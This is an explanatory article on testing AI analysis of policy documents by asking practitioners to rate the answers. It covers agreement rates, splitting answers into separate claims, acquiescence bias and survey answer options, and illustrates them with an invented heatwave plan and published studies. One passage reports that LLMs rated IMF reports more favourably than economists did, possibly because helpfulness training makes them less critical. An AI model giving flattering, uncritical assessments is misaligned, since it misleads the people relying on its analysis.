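# Testing AI analysis of policy documents by asking practitioners whether they agree

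## What practitioner agreement is meant to test

A language-model tool for policy documents answers questions about an official text, such as a national strategy, a regulation or a city's emergency plan. The user supplies or picks a document and types a question. A large language model (LLM), software trained on a very large body of text to produce replies to the text it receives, then returns an answer, usually with reasons and with quotations or page references so that a reader can find the passage. One way to test the answers is to show them to people who know the document from their work and ask whether they agree, disagree or are unsure about each one. The main result is then the share of "agree" marks.

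Existing tools differ in how much interpretation they attempt. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, built an assistant called the AI Recap, described in OECD's *Exploring the use of LLMs in policy tasks* (2024). It searches more than 1,000 documents on AI policy, lets the user choose one, and shows its answer beside the original PDF with links to the relevant pages. It handles only questions that the documents answer explicitly. In *Artificial intelligence in critical synthesis of public health responses to violence*, Cook, Cook and colleagues (2026) went further with a tool that answers questions about 343 British documents on violence. Users can choose between a plain synthesis of the documents and a mode that offers critical analysis and interpretation. Interpretive answers are much harder to check than answers stated explicitly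 in the documents.

### Why ask practitioners

A person can write an answer key for questions about a document's contents. RAND's *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* does roughly this, assembling claims that a reader can check for faithfulness to the source reports. Human coding can also serve as an answer key. The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) reports about 85% agreement between human coders and its AI Reader, a tool that extracts summaries from policy evaluations and audits.

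Many questions about a policy, such as whether its budget is enough or whether it neglects anyone, have no answer key. Even for the simpler task of sorting innovation policies into fixed categories, Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues (2026) note in *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses* that no gold-standard labels exist. The opinion of people who drafted or run the policy is then about the best available standard for judging an answer.

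These people also know things that aren't in the text. A drafter remembers which target was a compromise, and a service manager knows which promised post has been vacant for a year. People who gave feedback on Cook and colleagues' violence-policy tool attributed its weaker syntheses on local government to gaps in the available documents, which requires some knowledge of what the collection should contain.

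Practitioners are still imperfect judges. OECD warns that evaluation by domain experts is expensive and prone to fatigue and error. Its policy analysts at first disagreed with one another 51.1% of the time about whether the AI Recap should avoid a sensitive question or answer it cautiously.

### The procedure, with an invented example

Suppose a city has a heatwave plan and wants to know whether it can rely on an AI tool's analysis of the plan. This example and its numbers are invented.

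Somebody first writes 30 questions. Ten are text questions, which the document's wording settles, such as "At what temperature does the city open its cooling centres?" The other twenty are judgement questions about how good, complete or workable the policy is, such as "Does the plan do enough for people who live alone?" The tool receives the document and the questions and returns 30 answers, each with a short reason and a quotation. People then rate these answers. An "answer" here always means the tool's reply to one question about one document.

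Five evaluators, all practitioners who know the document from their work, then rate every answer. Some helped draft the heat plan, and others run services under it. Each evaluator reads the question and the tool's answer and marks "agree", "disagree" or "unsure". The 30 answers receive 150 ratings, of which 108 are "agree", 18 "disagree" and 24 "unsure".

The agreement rate is the share of all ratings that are "agree", which here is 108 out of 150, or 72%. The rate needs to be reported with its denominator, because leaving out the "unsure" ratings raises it to 86%. The kind of question makes an even bigger difference, with 96% agreement on the text questions (48 of 50) and 60% on the judgement questions (60 of 100).

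An "agree" also means something different in the two groups. An evaluator who accepts the answer about the cooling centres has compared it with a sentence in the plan, or with a memory of that sentence. When the same evaluator accepts that the plan does too little for people who live alone, they are giving a professional opinion that matches the tool's output, and a colleague could disagree without having misread anything.

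### Rating an answer or writing one

The heat-plan test uses an endorsement design, in which evaluators see the AI's answer and say whether they agree with it. In the alternative, an independent-answer design, evaluators answer the question themselves without seeing the AI's answer, and someone then compares the two.

| What the test can measure | Endorsement design | Independent-answer design |
| --- | --- | --- |
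| Whether people who know the policy accept the AI's answer | Yes, directly | Only indirectly, since they might also have accepted an answer unlike their own |
| Whether they would have given the same answer unaided | No | Yes |
| Errors in the AI's answer | Those that evaluators notice | Those that produce a mismatch, mixed with the evaluators' own errors |
| Points that the AI's answer leaves out | Only if evaluators think of them or the form asks | Yes, where an evaluator's own answer contains them |
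| Good points that evaluators had not thought of | Yes, evaluators can credit them | No, they look like mismatches |

The endorsement design is much faster, since practitioners can mark an answer in seconds but need minutes to write one. Its weakness is anchoring, in which seeing an existing answer pulls the reader's judgement towards it.

Cole and colleagues ran a large independent-answer comparison. Experts in six countries had filled in an OECD survey on science and innovation policy, coding each initiative by policy instrument, target group and theme. OpenAI's GPT-4o then filled in the same survey for 845 initiatives, using web pages the experts had cited. On average, it chose at least one of the expert's labels in 84% of initiatives for themes, 85% for instruments and 95% for target groups. This standard is lenient, and the model could meet it more easily by assigning many labels. It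 assigned 2,336 instrument labels, while the experts assigned 1,281. The free-text descriptions of each initiative's objectives matched far less well. A second copy of GPT-4o compared them and rated about 36% as having no overlap.

A mismatch like that need not mean that either side was wrong. In the objectives field, the model tended to describe how a policy would work, while the experts wrote about its broader aims. Sometimes, though, the human is wrong. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) compares human and LLM readings of online shops' privacy policies and lists human error among the causes of discrepancy. The human readers had missed one item in a policy spread over 26 fold-out menus.

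*Decoding the Legalese* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used elements of both designs on a single system, which extracts statements about personal data from company privacy policies and labels them. Two of its authors reviewed the extracted statements and accepted 500 of 506 (about 99%) as valid. They then labelled the valid statements without seeing the model's labels, and matched the model between 52% and 98.5% of the time, depending on the field. Agreement can therefore be near 100% for one part of a system's output and near 50% for another. The difference doesn't measure anchoring, because recognising a statement about data sharing is easier than naming its purpose.

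When the human's and model's labels differed, Tang and colleagues also had the other evaluator choose between them without knowing which came from the model. Evaluators chose the model's label significantly more often than chance would predict in four of the 17 fields, and the human's label in none. An independent human answer is therefore a second reading of the document, and treating it as the truth would have counted some of the model's better labels as errors.

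### Four claims behind one percentage

A high agreement rate can support four different claims: that the answers are faithful to the text, that they are correct about the policy, that they are complete, and that they are useful. Some of these claims can easily be true when others are false.

Suppose the heat plan lists twelve cooling centres and the tool says there are twelve. The answer is faithful, and anyone with the document can confirm it. But if two of the centres closed last winter, the answer is wrong about the policy as it now operates, and only someone who works with the centres is likely to know. That evaluator has to work out whether the question is about the document or the city, because "agree" is the right mark only for the document. Practitioners add most when judging correctness, because they know things the document doesn't include. When judging faithfulness, they may do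 no better than a careful outsider, and possibly worse if they rate from memory of an earlier draft.

Completeness is harder to judge from agreement, because evaluators mark what is in front of them. All five may accept an answer that names three groups at risk from heat, and none may notice that outdoor workers are missing. A direct measure is coverage, which is how much of the important content in the document the answers address. Colby, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *PolicyPulse*, measured something close to coverage for a tool that sorts online discussions into themes for policy researchers. Two researchers listed the themes in an authoritative report on each of two topics and counted how many appeared in the tool's output, whether or not anyone approved of that output. They found 11 of 15 themes for climate change and 16 of 19 for children and social media.

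A comparison can also leave out much of an AI's output. *DOCKET* (2026) is a benchmark that compares LLM feedback on proposed US regulations with the comments that people and organisations submitted. Its agreement rate counts only pairs of claims about the same thing, so it covers between a fifth and a third of what the models wrote.

An answer is useful if it helps readers do their work. It can be faithful, correct and complete and still tell the heat team nothing new. The OECD studied usefulness by observing 12 policy analysts working with the AI Recap, and found that search time fell by 46.8% compared with its existing tools. Asking people takes fewer resources than observing them, and it works better when they rate each quality separately. In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026), five experts with experience of government policymaking rated each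 of 240 recommendations. They marked its relevance to the evidence, its factual match with a human-written recommendation and, as a separate yes or no, whether anyone could act on it. A single "agree" combines such qualities, so nobody can tell afterwards which ones the practitioner agreed with.

For the heat plan, the 96% agreement on text questions is decent evidence that the answers were faithful to the text, and also that they were correct if the evaluators drew on what they know about the city. The 60% on judgement questions shows how often the five evaluators found the tool's opinions acceptable. Neither figure gives much evidence about whether the answers covered what matters in the plan or would help anyone run it.

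### Two tests with practitioners

No published study seems to have done what the heat-plan test does, which is to ask people who worked on a policy to judge answers about the policy document using only the options "agree", "disagree" and "unsure". The evidence comes from similar studies. Cook and colleagues' study is close in subject. They invited eight policymakers and service providers, along with 30 researchers, to try their violence-policy tool. But they collected comments and did not report an agreement rate, and they state that they did not set out to validate the tool.

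*Identifying Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Robotics with Large Language Models* (Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues, 2025) uses the most similar method. The researchers worked with four teams whose robots adjust their own behaviour as conditions change. One robot takes laptops apart, a small swarm makes deliveries in a warehouse, one system predicts the motion of an autonomous ship, and one robot loads factory machines. The researchers gave each team's requirements document to ten LLMs with seven questions about where uncertainty comes from, what it affects and how engineers might reduce it. They gathered the distinct responses, removed any sign of which model had produced them, and gave them to one senior and one junior practitioner from each team. The practitioners had 20 minutes to rate every response on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

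This is an endorsement design, with "neutral" roughly equivalent to "unsure". Depending on the model, practitioners agreed or strongly agreed with 65–72% of responses in the laptop case, 83–88% in the warehouse case, 79–86% in the ship case and 63–76% in the factory case. Only the warehouse swarm had the best result, over 80% agreement and no strong disagreement. In the factory case, practitioners disagreed with 15–23% of responses and strongly disagreed with another 4–5%. Each percentage is based on ratings from two people.

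When asked in general terms during the discussion after the rating, all eight practitioners said that the uncertainties were realistic and the responses logical, including the pair who had just rejected roughly a fifth or more of them. This is a good reason to collect a mark on every answer. The practitioners also said that some of the uncertainties were new to them and valuable. An independent-answer design would have recorded those as mismatches.

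Sartaj and colleagues report that practitioners who could not confirm a point outside their own phase of the work either disagreed or stayed neutral. People who worked only on development, for example, knew little about what goes wrong in operation, and people who worked only on operation knew little about development. A "disagree" in these data can therefore mean "this is wrong" or "I wouldn't know", and the published percentages don't separate the two.

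*Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that the same group later built on this work and tested with 16 practitioners. Ten gave the tool's overall utility one of the top two ratings, but only eight did so for the LLM's responses. The structured prompting was the most popular feature, with 14 such ratings. People can value how a tool organises their work while being lukewarm about its answers.

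The other case is almost entirely about usefulness. Under a South Korean *jeonse* lease, the tenant pays a large deposit up front, and a public institution guarantees its return if the landlord defaults. In *From Forecasts to Auditable Reports*, Kim and Yoontae Hwang (2026) developed a system that forecasts how often these guarantees will fail and has an LLM draft a report from the forecast and a fixed record of evidence. They sent one representative report to 51 analysts and other practitioners in guarantee work. Respondents rated seven statements about it, and its overall helpfulness, on five-point scales.

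The share of practitioners who agreed with a statement, by rating it 4 or 5, ranged from 62.7% to 90.2%. Of the 51 practitioners, 46 agreed that the report merited a pilot, and 46 agreed that its contents were checkable. Forty-five rated its overall helpfulness 4 or 5. The fewest, 32, agreed that the report helped them detect errors or overstatements in its explanations.

Respondents rated the document as a working aid, and no one marked its individual statements right or wrong. Kim tested faithfulness separately, with automatic checks on other reports, and found failures that a general impression could easily miss. Only 21.9% of full reports mentioned the period that mattered most when the models worked from loosely organised data, compared with 90.6% when the evidence was selected and the order of the report fixed in advance. The survey also had no control group or random sample, and Kim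 works at the corporation that issues the guarantees.

The gap between 46 and 32 is probably the most informative result in the survey. More practitioners said they could check the report than said it would help them find its mistakes. All of them were judging one representative report, so even the 32 were only giving an opinion about catching errors, and the survey has no count of errors caught to compare with that opinion.

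## Writing the questions and the answer options

Kim's respondents gave their opinion of a whole report, and the heat-plan evaluators mark whole answers, so one mark covers several statements, some of which may be wrong. The test's designer can prevent much of this before rating starts by splitting the answers into smaller pieces and offering rating options that each mean one thing.

### Splitting an answer into claims

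Suppose the tool answers the question "Does the plan do enough for people who live alone?" with this paragraph, which is invented like the rest of the example:

> The plan identifies people who live alone as at risk and promises each of them a daily phone call during a red alert. The calls go only to residents who sign up for a register, so they will miss many of the most isolated. The plan does too little for people who live alone.

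One of the evaluators runs the phone line. She agrees with the conclusion but sees two errors in the analysis, because she knows that the plan promises calls only to people on the register and that family doctors began adding patients to it last year. If she can give only one mark, she will probably choose "agree" because of the conclusion, and the results won't show the errors. A colleague with the same opinions might choose "disagree" because of the errors.

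The paragraph contains at least five claims that can be right or wrong separately.

| Claim | Kind | What would make it wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plan names people who live alone as a group at risk | Text | The plan's list of groups leaves them out |
| The plan promises everyone who lives alone a daily call during a red alert | Text | The plan promises calls only to people on the register |
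| Residents have to add themselves to the register | Text | The plan lets doctors or relatives add them |
| A register that people have to join will miss many of the most isolated | Judgement | Isolated people turn out to join at a high rate |
| The plan does too little for people who live alone | Judgement | The calls and other measures are adequate, in the evaluator's opinion |

Each claim has to make sense without the others, so "each of them" becomes "everyone who lives alone". Qualifiers have to stay, because "will miss many of the most isolated" is a weaker claim than "will miss the most isolated". The third claim includes "according to the plan" so that the evaluator judges it against the document, even if practice has since changed.

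Splitting the claims up loses the reasoning that connects them. Someone could accept the first four and still think they don't justify the fifth. The form can include a separate question about this, such as "Do these reasons support the conclusion?"

The agreement rate per claim differs from the agreement rate per answer, so readers need to know which one they have. If 90% of claims are right and errors are independent, only 59% of five-claim answers are entirely right (0.9⁵ = 0.59). Real errors tend to cluster, since a mistake about the register also undermines the claim about whom it misses, so the share of entirely right answers would be higher than 59%. Long answers also contribute more claims than short ones. To give every answer the same weight, the analyst can calculate the rate within each answer and then average across answers.

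The main cost is time. Thirty answers with five claims each would need 750 ratings from the five evaluators instead of 150.

*LADFA* (Yuan, Matyunin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the benefit of rating each part of an output separately. The system it describes uses LLMs to read a company's privacy policy and extract which personal data goes from whom to whom. Each output has six parts, including the type of data, the flow itself and the purpose of the processing. Three of the authors rated every part of 150 outputs from the privacy policy of a Honda app, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), which came to 900 ratings per person. One evaluator's average was 6.95 for the type of data and 4.60 for the purpose. A single rating per output would not have shown that this evaluator's doubts were mostly about purposes.

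### Text questions and judgement questions

Two careful readers who have only the document should give the same answer to a text question, such as "Does the plan name a body responsible for the cooling centres?" They could easily disagree on a judgement question, such as "Is it clear who is responsible for the cooling centres?", even after reading the same sentence.

The best comparison of the two kinds comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which publishes a staff report on each member country's economy, usually every year. In *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, Ganum and Atashbar (2026) gave these reports to several of OpenAI's GPT models. The models answered 40 yes/no questions about each report, such as whether it covered financial risks from climate change. They also used a scale from 1 to 4, in steps of 0.1, to rate how well the report analysed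 the links between finance and the wider economy, assessed systemic risks, and connected those risks to its policy advice. IMF economists had answered the same questionnaire, so this is an independent-answer design.

On the yes/no questions, the three more advanced models gave the economists' answer 76–81% of the time for the 2024 reports. Headline accuracy on the ratings was nearly as high, at 71–75%. However, Ganum and Atashbar counted a rating as accurate if the model and the economists were on the same side of 3, so a 3.0 matched a 4.0 but not a 2.9. The overall rating was exactly the same in only 0–5% of reports, within half a point in 66–74%, and within one point in 91–98%. How accurate the models appear therefore depends heavily on what counts as a match.

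This also affects the comparison between kinds of question. Ganum and Atashbar estimate from a regression on the 2024 answers that the chance of an exact match was about 80% for factual questions, 71% for open-ended ones and 7% for ratings. The 7% is low mostly because a rating can take 31 values, so two economists with nearly identical opinions would often differ by a tenth of a point. The modest gap between 80% and 71% is a better guide to how much harder judgement is, because factual and open-ended questions both appear among the yes/no items. The newest model in the study was GPT-5, from August 2025, so the percentages themselves are probably out of date.

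The models also gave higher ratings than the economists did. Their ratings varied less and were rarely low. The economists gave a 3 or higher to only 71% of the 2024 reports that OpenAI's o1 rated 3 or higher. Ganum and Atashbar suggest that the models may give credit to a report just for having a section on risk, or that training a model to be helpful makes it less critical. The economists may also have rated each report against others they had read, while the model saw one report at a time.

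Generosity like this would be hard to detect by asking for agreement. If the tool answers that the heat plan covers hospitals "well", an evaluator who would have said "fairly well" may still mark "agree" because the difference is too small to object to. All twenty judgement answers could be slightly too favourable to the plan and still get a high agreement rate.

A question that looks factual can also require judgement. One of the IMF's yes/no items asked whether a report covered financial-sector policies outside a given list. The models often answered yes and cited a passage on deposit insurance, payment systems or financial technology. The passages were real, but the economists generally answered no because they counted only substantive discussion. On climate risk, GPT-4o sometimes answered yes if the report merely mentioned that the country was vulnerable to climate change. When the newer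 models differed from the economists on that item, they tended to make the opposite mistake, answering no where an economist had found coverage. "Does the report cover X?" doesn't specify how much coverage is enough, so the respondent has to guess.

Cole and colleagues found something similar when they compared GPT-4o's labels for innovation policies with those of national experts. Agreement was highest for labels with a clear meaning, such as tax relief for firms that invest in research, public research institutes, and net zero transitions in energy. It was lowest for "procurement programmes for R&D and innovation", "firms of any age" and "public research debates". They attribute low agreement to broad or abstract labels and to overlapping categories. "Firms of any age", for example, is true of almost any policy that doesn't mention age, so whether someone ticks it depends largely on habit.

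Some of the disagreement in a practitioner test will come from the questions. "Does the plan address outdoor workers?" is a poor text question because one evaluator will accept a single mention and another will require a measure with a budget. "Does the plan contain any measure specifically for outdoor workers?" is much better. If the city also wants to know whether the measure is any good, that needs a separate judgement question. Text and judgement questions should have separate agreement rates, because an overall rate depends on how many of each kind the test includes.

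### What evaluators see besides the answer

The designer also has to decide whether to show evaluators the tool's reasons and quotations. The IMF study supports showing them. Ganum and Atashbar required the models to give a justification and a direct quote, which showed them that the unexpected "yes" answers came from an over-literal reading. Without the justifications and quotes, those answers would have looked like ordinary errors or like discoveries that the economists had missed.

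A quotation also makes rating text questions faster and more reliable, since evaluators don't have to remember the text. But an accurate quotation can be incomplete. If the plan promises cooling centres in every district on page 12 but makes them subject to funding on page 40, an evaluator who reads only the quoted sentence will agree with a claim that the full document doesn't support. A page reference or a link to the passage helps if evaluators have time to use it.

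However, when the form shows the AI's reasons, "agree" becomes ambiguous again. It can mean that the conclusion is right, that the reasons are right, or both. The form can avoid this by asking about the conclusion first and the reasons afterwards. Reasons may also persuade an evaluator to agree with a conclusion they would otherwise have rejected. For judgement questions, which no sentence in the plan can settle, that is a reason to record the evaluator's answer on the conclusion before showing the reasons.

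All evaluators should see the same saved output. When Ganum and Atashbar ran GPT-4.1 twice with the same instructions on reports for 35 countries, 93% of the yes/no answers were the same, and 83% of the ratings stayed on the same side of 3. If each of the five evaluators generated their own answers with the tool, some of their apparent disagreement would come from reading different texts.

### Acquiescence

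Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says. More than a hundred studies have documented this tendency, called acquiescence, according to Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*. They describe three explanations, each with some evidence behind it. Some people are agreeable by temperament and want to avoid friction. Others assume that the researcher believes the statement and defer to someone who seems to know more. Others take a shortcut, because looking for reasons to accept a statement is easier than looking for reasons to reject it. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes a version of the shortcut in which people automatically accept a statement as they take it in, and reconsider it only if they are able and motivated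 to make the effort.

All three could affect the heat-plan test. Evaluators may not want to embarrass the colleague who bought the tool, the answers are fluent and confident, and there are thirty to review. Unlike anchoring, acquiescence doesn't change what the evaluator thinks. An acquiescent evaluator would have agreed with the opposite answer too.

That difference suggests a way to measure acquiescence. In one of the experiments that Saris and colleagues analysed, one random group said whether they agreed that doctors usually discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it. Another group got the same statement with "rarely" in place of "usually". Without acquiescence, the share who agree with "usually" should equal the share who disagree with "rarely". With acquiescence, it will be larger. For the heat plan, half of the evaluators could rate "The plan does too little for people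 who live alone" and the other half "The plan does enough for people who live alone". If 60% agreed with the first statement and only 45% disagreed with the second, the 15-point gap would suggest acquiescence. Five evaluators are far too few for this comparison, because one person's opinion would change the result by more than 15 points.

Another weakness of agree/disagree questions is that a "disagree" doesn't show the direction of the disagreement. If the tool says that the plan's support for care homes is adequate, one evaluator may disagree because they think it is excellent and another because they think it is dreadful. Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a reconsideration of the use of agree-disagree questions*, break the process of answering into steps. Respondents understand the statement, work out what it is about (here, how good the support is), and form an opinion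 on that. They then judge how far their opinion is from the word in the statement, decide whether that distance amounts to agreement or disagreement, and choose an option. Someone who thinks that the plan does "somewhat too little" for people who live alone could reasonably agree or disagree that it does "far too little".

### Asking for the substantive answer

The usual remedy is to drop the statement and ask about its subject directly. Survey researchers call this an item-specific question because its answer options are specific to that question. Instead of asking evaluators whether they agree that the plan does too little for people who live alone, researchers ask how much the plan does for those people, with the options "far too little", "somewhat too little", "about right" and "too much". Someone then places the AI's answer on the same scale and compares it with the evaluators' answers.

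Saris and colleagues tested whether this produces better data, using a simple model of how an answer comes about. A recorded answer *Y* consists of a systematic part *T* and random error *e*, and the systematic part combines the person's real opinion *F* with an effect *M* of the question format:

*Y* = *hT* + *e*, and *T* = *vF* + *mM*

When all the variables except the error are standardised, *h*² is the reliability of the question and *v*² its validity. Their product, *q*² = *h*²*v*², is the share of variation in recorded answers that comes from real differences of opinion. Saris and colleagues call it the quality of the question. They could estimate it because people in the European Social Survey answered the same questions twice in different formats, about an hour apart.

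In 14 countries, the question about doctors discussing treatments had an average quality of 0.74 when people chose a frequency, from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always". Quality fell to 0.37 when people agreed or disagreed that doctors "usually" did this, and to 0.20 when the word was "rarely". A question about whether doctors treat patients as equals gave almost the same results. In ten countries, questions about people's own jobs scored about 0.8 in the item-specific format and about 0.6 when people said how true a statement was. Acquiescence probably doesn't explain that second gap, because it should reduce validity, which was close to 1 in both formats. The loss came from random error.

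The question of whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients was an exception. Its item-specific version had a quality of only 0.21, while the version with "usually" reached 0.48. Saris and colleagues think respondents had no way of knowing the answer. Better answer options can't produce good data from people who lack the knowledge, and some evaluators will lack it for some parts of any policy.

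Later work is less one-sided. Dykema and colleagues reviewed 20 experiments that compared the two formats directly.

| Outcome | Item-specific better | No consistent difference | Agree/disagree better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validity | 3 studies | 6 studies | None |
| Reliability | 5 studies | 2 studies | 2 studies |
| Acquiescence | 4 studies | 4 studies | None |

They still recommend item-specific questions for most purposes, but *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) finds little evidence that rewriting the options improves the data. Item-specific questions also take more effort when the options change from one question to the next. Dykema and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which people spent longer on item-specific options, which could mean that they were thinking harder or that the task was more tiring.

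The case against "agree" is somewhat stronger for a test of an AI tool than these mixed results suggest. Many surveys use agreement to compare people, for example to see whether those who score high on one attitude also score high on another. That comparison can still be valid if everyone agrees a little too readily. But a test that reports an agreement rate is reporting the share of people who endorse a statement. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* notes that asking for agreement can inflate this share, while the effect on relationships with other measures is less clear.

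Most of this research, however, is about members of the public answering questions about themselves or society. Dykema and colleagues report that acquiescence is more common among people with less education, and practitioners are mostly well educated and know the subject. Some apparent acquiescence may also be inattention. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* traced one relationship reported in earlier research to inattentive and fraudulent respondents in an online panel. None of these studies measured how readily practitioners agree with an AI's answers about their own policy, so they don't provide a standard correction for the 72%.

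An item-specific question can still show the AI's claim and ask how accurate it is, with options such as "accurate", "overstated", "understated" and "wrong". This is as fast as an endorsement design but avoids the word "agree". It also records the direction of any disagreement, which the city would need to find out whether the tool overrates the plan.

### What "unsure" can mean

The third option on the heat-plan form, "unsure", causes more problems than the other two because an evaluator can choose it for at least four unrelated reasons.

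| What the evaluator means | Example | What it tells the city about | A clearer option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They don't know | A paramedic reads a claim about the housing budget | The evaluator's experience | "I don't know this part of the policy" |
| The text is ambiguous | One page opens the cooling centres "in extreme heat", another at 32°C | The document | "The document supports more than one reading" |
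| The answer is partly right | The tool gives the correct temperature and the wrong opening hours | The answer | "Partly right", with space to say which part |
| They would rather not say | A drafter thinks the budget is too small, and her manager will see the form | The conditions of the test | "Prefer not to answer" |

Only "partly right" is a criticism of the tool. Splitting answers into separate claims, such as one for the temperature and one for the opening hours, leaves fewer answers that are partly right. An ambiguous text may be the most useful finding for the people who maintain the plan, although it has little to do with whether the AI works. But if the tool confidently stated one reading where the document supports two, the evaluator may want to mark that as an error too. Reluctance is a reason to collect ratings anonymously, especially for judgement questions, where agreeing with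 the AI can amount to criticising an employer.

The scale in Sartaj and colleagues' robotics study had no option for lack of knowledge, and removing its middle option would have made this problem worse. *Measurement Gap*, a paper on political knowledge, cites an analysis of 180 media polls in which fewer than 9% of surveys offered an explicit "don't know" or "not sure" option. When that option is missing, some people guess correctly, so the poll overestimates how much the public knows. Evaluators who can't say "I don't know" will also have to guess, and they are more likely to guess "agree" because of acquiescence.

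A vague option can also distort comparisons between evaluators. In *RoBuster*, annotators read reports of physiotherapy and rehabilitation trials, marked passages relevant to the risk of bias, and answered standard questions about each trial. In 82.85% of their disagreements about the answers, one annotator had given an answer and the other had "No Information", the default when someone marked no passage. In many of their agreements, both had "No Information". Two heat-plan evaluators who mark "unsure" will likewise count as agreeing, even if one has never seen the budget and the other thinks it contradicts itself.

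### Counting the "unsure" ratings

The heat plan's two agreement rates are both correct, but they measure different things. Evaluators accepted the answer in 72% of all 150 ratings, and in 86% of the 126 ratings left after excluding the 24 "unsure" ones.

The 86% is probably too high as an estimate of what the acceptance rate would have been if everyone had decided, though people often read it that way. This reading assumes that the 24 unsure ratings would have split six to one, like the rest, giving about 21 more acceptances and 3 more rejections. But evaluators are more likely to be unsure about difficult answers, which the tool is also more likely to get wrong.

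Reporting a range avoids the assumption. If every "unsure" would have become a "disagree", the agreement rate stays at 72%. If every one would have become an "agree", it rises to 88% (132 out of 150). The 16-point width of the range is the share of "unsure" ratings. Unlike the margin of error in an opinion poll, the range covers only the undecided ratings and doesn't account for the possibility that five other practitioners would have marked the answers differently.

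At least 22 of the 24 "unsure" ratings were on the judgement questions, because 48 of the 50 ratings on the text questions were "agree". Agreement on the text questions is therefore between 96% and 100%, however the unsure evaluators would have decided. Agreement on the judgement questions could be anywhere from 60% to at least 82%, depending on those decisions. Leaving out the "unsure" ratings would raise it from 60% to between 77% and 79%.

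The clearer options remove much of this guesswork. Suppose the 24 ratings turn out to be 9 "I don't know this part of the policy", 5 "the document supports more than one reading", 8 "partly right" and 2 "prefer not to answer". The 9 and the 2 contain no opinion about the answer, so leaving them out is reasonable if the report gives their number. In the remaining 139 ratings, practitioners accepted the answer 108 times (78%), found something wrong with it 26 times (19%) and found the text unclear 5 times (4%). The original form showed only 18 of those 26 criticisms.

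### More points or different categories

Some tests use a five- or seven-point scale instead of a three-point one. Yuan and colleagues tested how this affects agreement between evaluators by calculating Gwet's AC1 on the original seven-point ratings and again after merging 1–3 into "disagree" and 5–7 into "agree", with 4 as neutral. Gwet's AC1 corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when evaluators always match.

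| Part of the output | AC1, seven points | AC1, three points | Identical ratings, seven points | Identical ratings, three points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of data | 0.85 | 0.94 | 89% | 96% |
| Data flow | 0.51 | 0.82 | 59% | 86% |
| Category of data | 0.37 | 0.56 | 43% | 59% |
| Purpose of processing | 0.21 | 0.48 | 33% | 53% |

The merger can only raise the share of identical ratings or leave it the same, even though the evaluators hadn't changed their minds. Two people who both chose 6 still match, and people who chose 5 and 7 now match as well. A test with high agreement between evaluators on three points is therefore not necessarily better than one with moderate agreement on seven. Most of the original disagreement about data flows was about strength of feeling, but much of the disagreement about purposes remained after the merger, so the evaluators did disagree there about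 whether the output was right. The evaluators were three of the system's own authors and worked from the same reference material, so outsiders might well have disagreed more.

It makes sense to collect answers on the finer scale and publish the coarser one next to it, since seven points can be merged into three but not the reverse. More points won't fix the problems with "agree", though. The Sociometric Research Foundation's *The Choice of Response Scales* reports that agree/disagree scales with more categories did no better than the usual five-point ones.

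Another approach is to offer categories that describe how a claim relates to the document. RAND sorted the claims in its benchmark into six categories of truthfulness, instead of true and false, to separate problems such as unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies, inferences and conflicting opinions. The AI systems it tested assigned claims to these categories with only 48–54% accuracy. *The Mirage of Grounded AI*, a summary written by ChatGPT and published by Pascal, lists the categories as explicitly true, inferred, partly true, divergent (where the source contains several positions), contradicted and unsupported. It gives an accuracy of 75–80% when the six are merged into two. A machine-written summary is weak evidence for the details, but the merged scale in *LADFA* would lead one to expect such a rise.

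Six categories can also form a scale that measures only one thing. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which models had to predict ratings by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire" depending on how false a claim is. RAND's categories also record what sort of problem a claim has, which is more useful to someone who has to fix the tool. An unsupported claim suggests that the model added something from outside the document, while a partly true one suggests that it used the right passage but got some of it wrong.

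Categories like RAND's fit the heat plan's text questions well. An evaluator could mark the claim about daily phone calls as "partly true" and the claim that residents add themselves to the register as "stated in the plan". The categories fit the judgement questions badly, because the plan neither states nor contradicts that it does too little for people who live alone. An item-specific scale from "far too little" to "too much" works better there. Using the categories also makes the form longer and leaves fewer marks per answer option. With five evaluators and six categories, three or four categories will often get only one mark each for a single claim, and the city will have to read the comments to find out why the evaluators chose differently.

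## Choosing the evaluators

Evaluators often choose different options because they know different things about the policy. Someone who wrote half of the heat plan is familiar with it, and so is someone who read it once for a meeting. At least five groups of people could say they know the plan from their work.

| Relationship to the plan | Example | Can judge well | Can judge less well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
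| Drafted it | The official who wrote the chapter on cooling centres | What the city meant by the wording, and which options it rejected | Whether a newcomer would understand the wording, and how the plan works in practice |
| Carries it out | The manager of a cooling centre | Whether the service runs as described | Parts of the plan that other services run |
| Has to comply with it | The owner of a care home | What the requirements cost and where they are unclear | Whether the benefit to others justifies the cost |
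| Audits it | An official in the city's audit office | Whether commitments have budgets, deadlines and records behind them | Medical questions, and anything nobody wrote down |
| Has studied it | A public health researcher | How the plan compares with other cities' plans and with research | Local facts that aren't in any document |

Outsiders sometimes have very little text to work from. When Cole and colleagues compared GPT-4o with national experts on innovation policy, they had to leave out between 25% (Germany) and 47% (Türkiye) of the policies the experts had described. For these policies, the experts had linked either no web page or pages with fewer than about 100 words. An outsider with only those pages could not have checked an answer about these policies.

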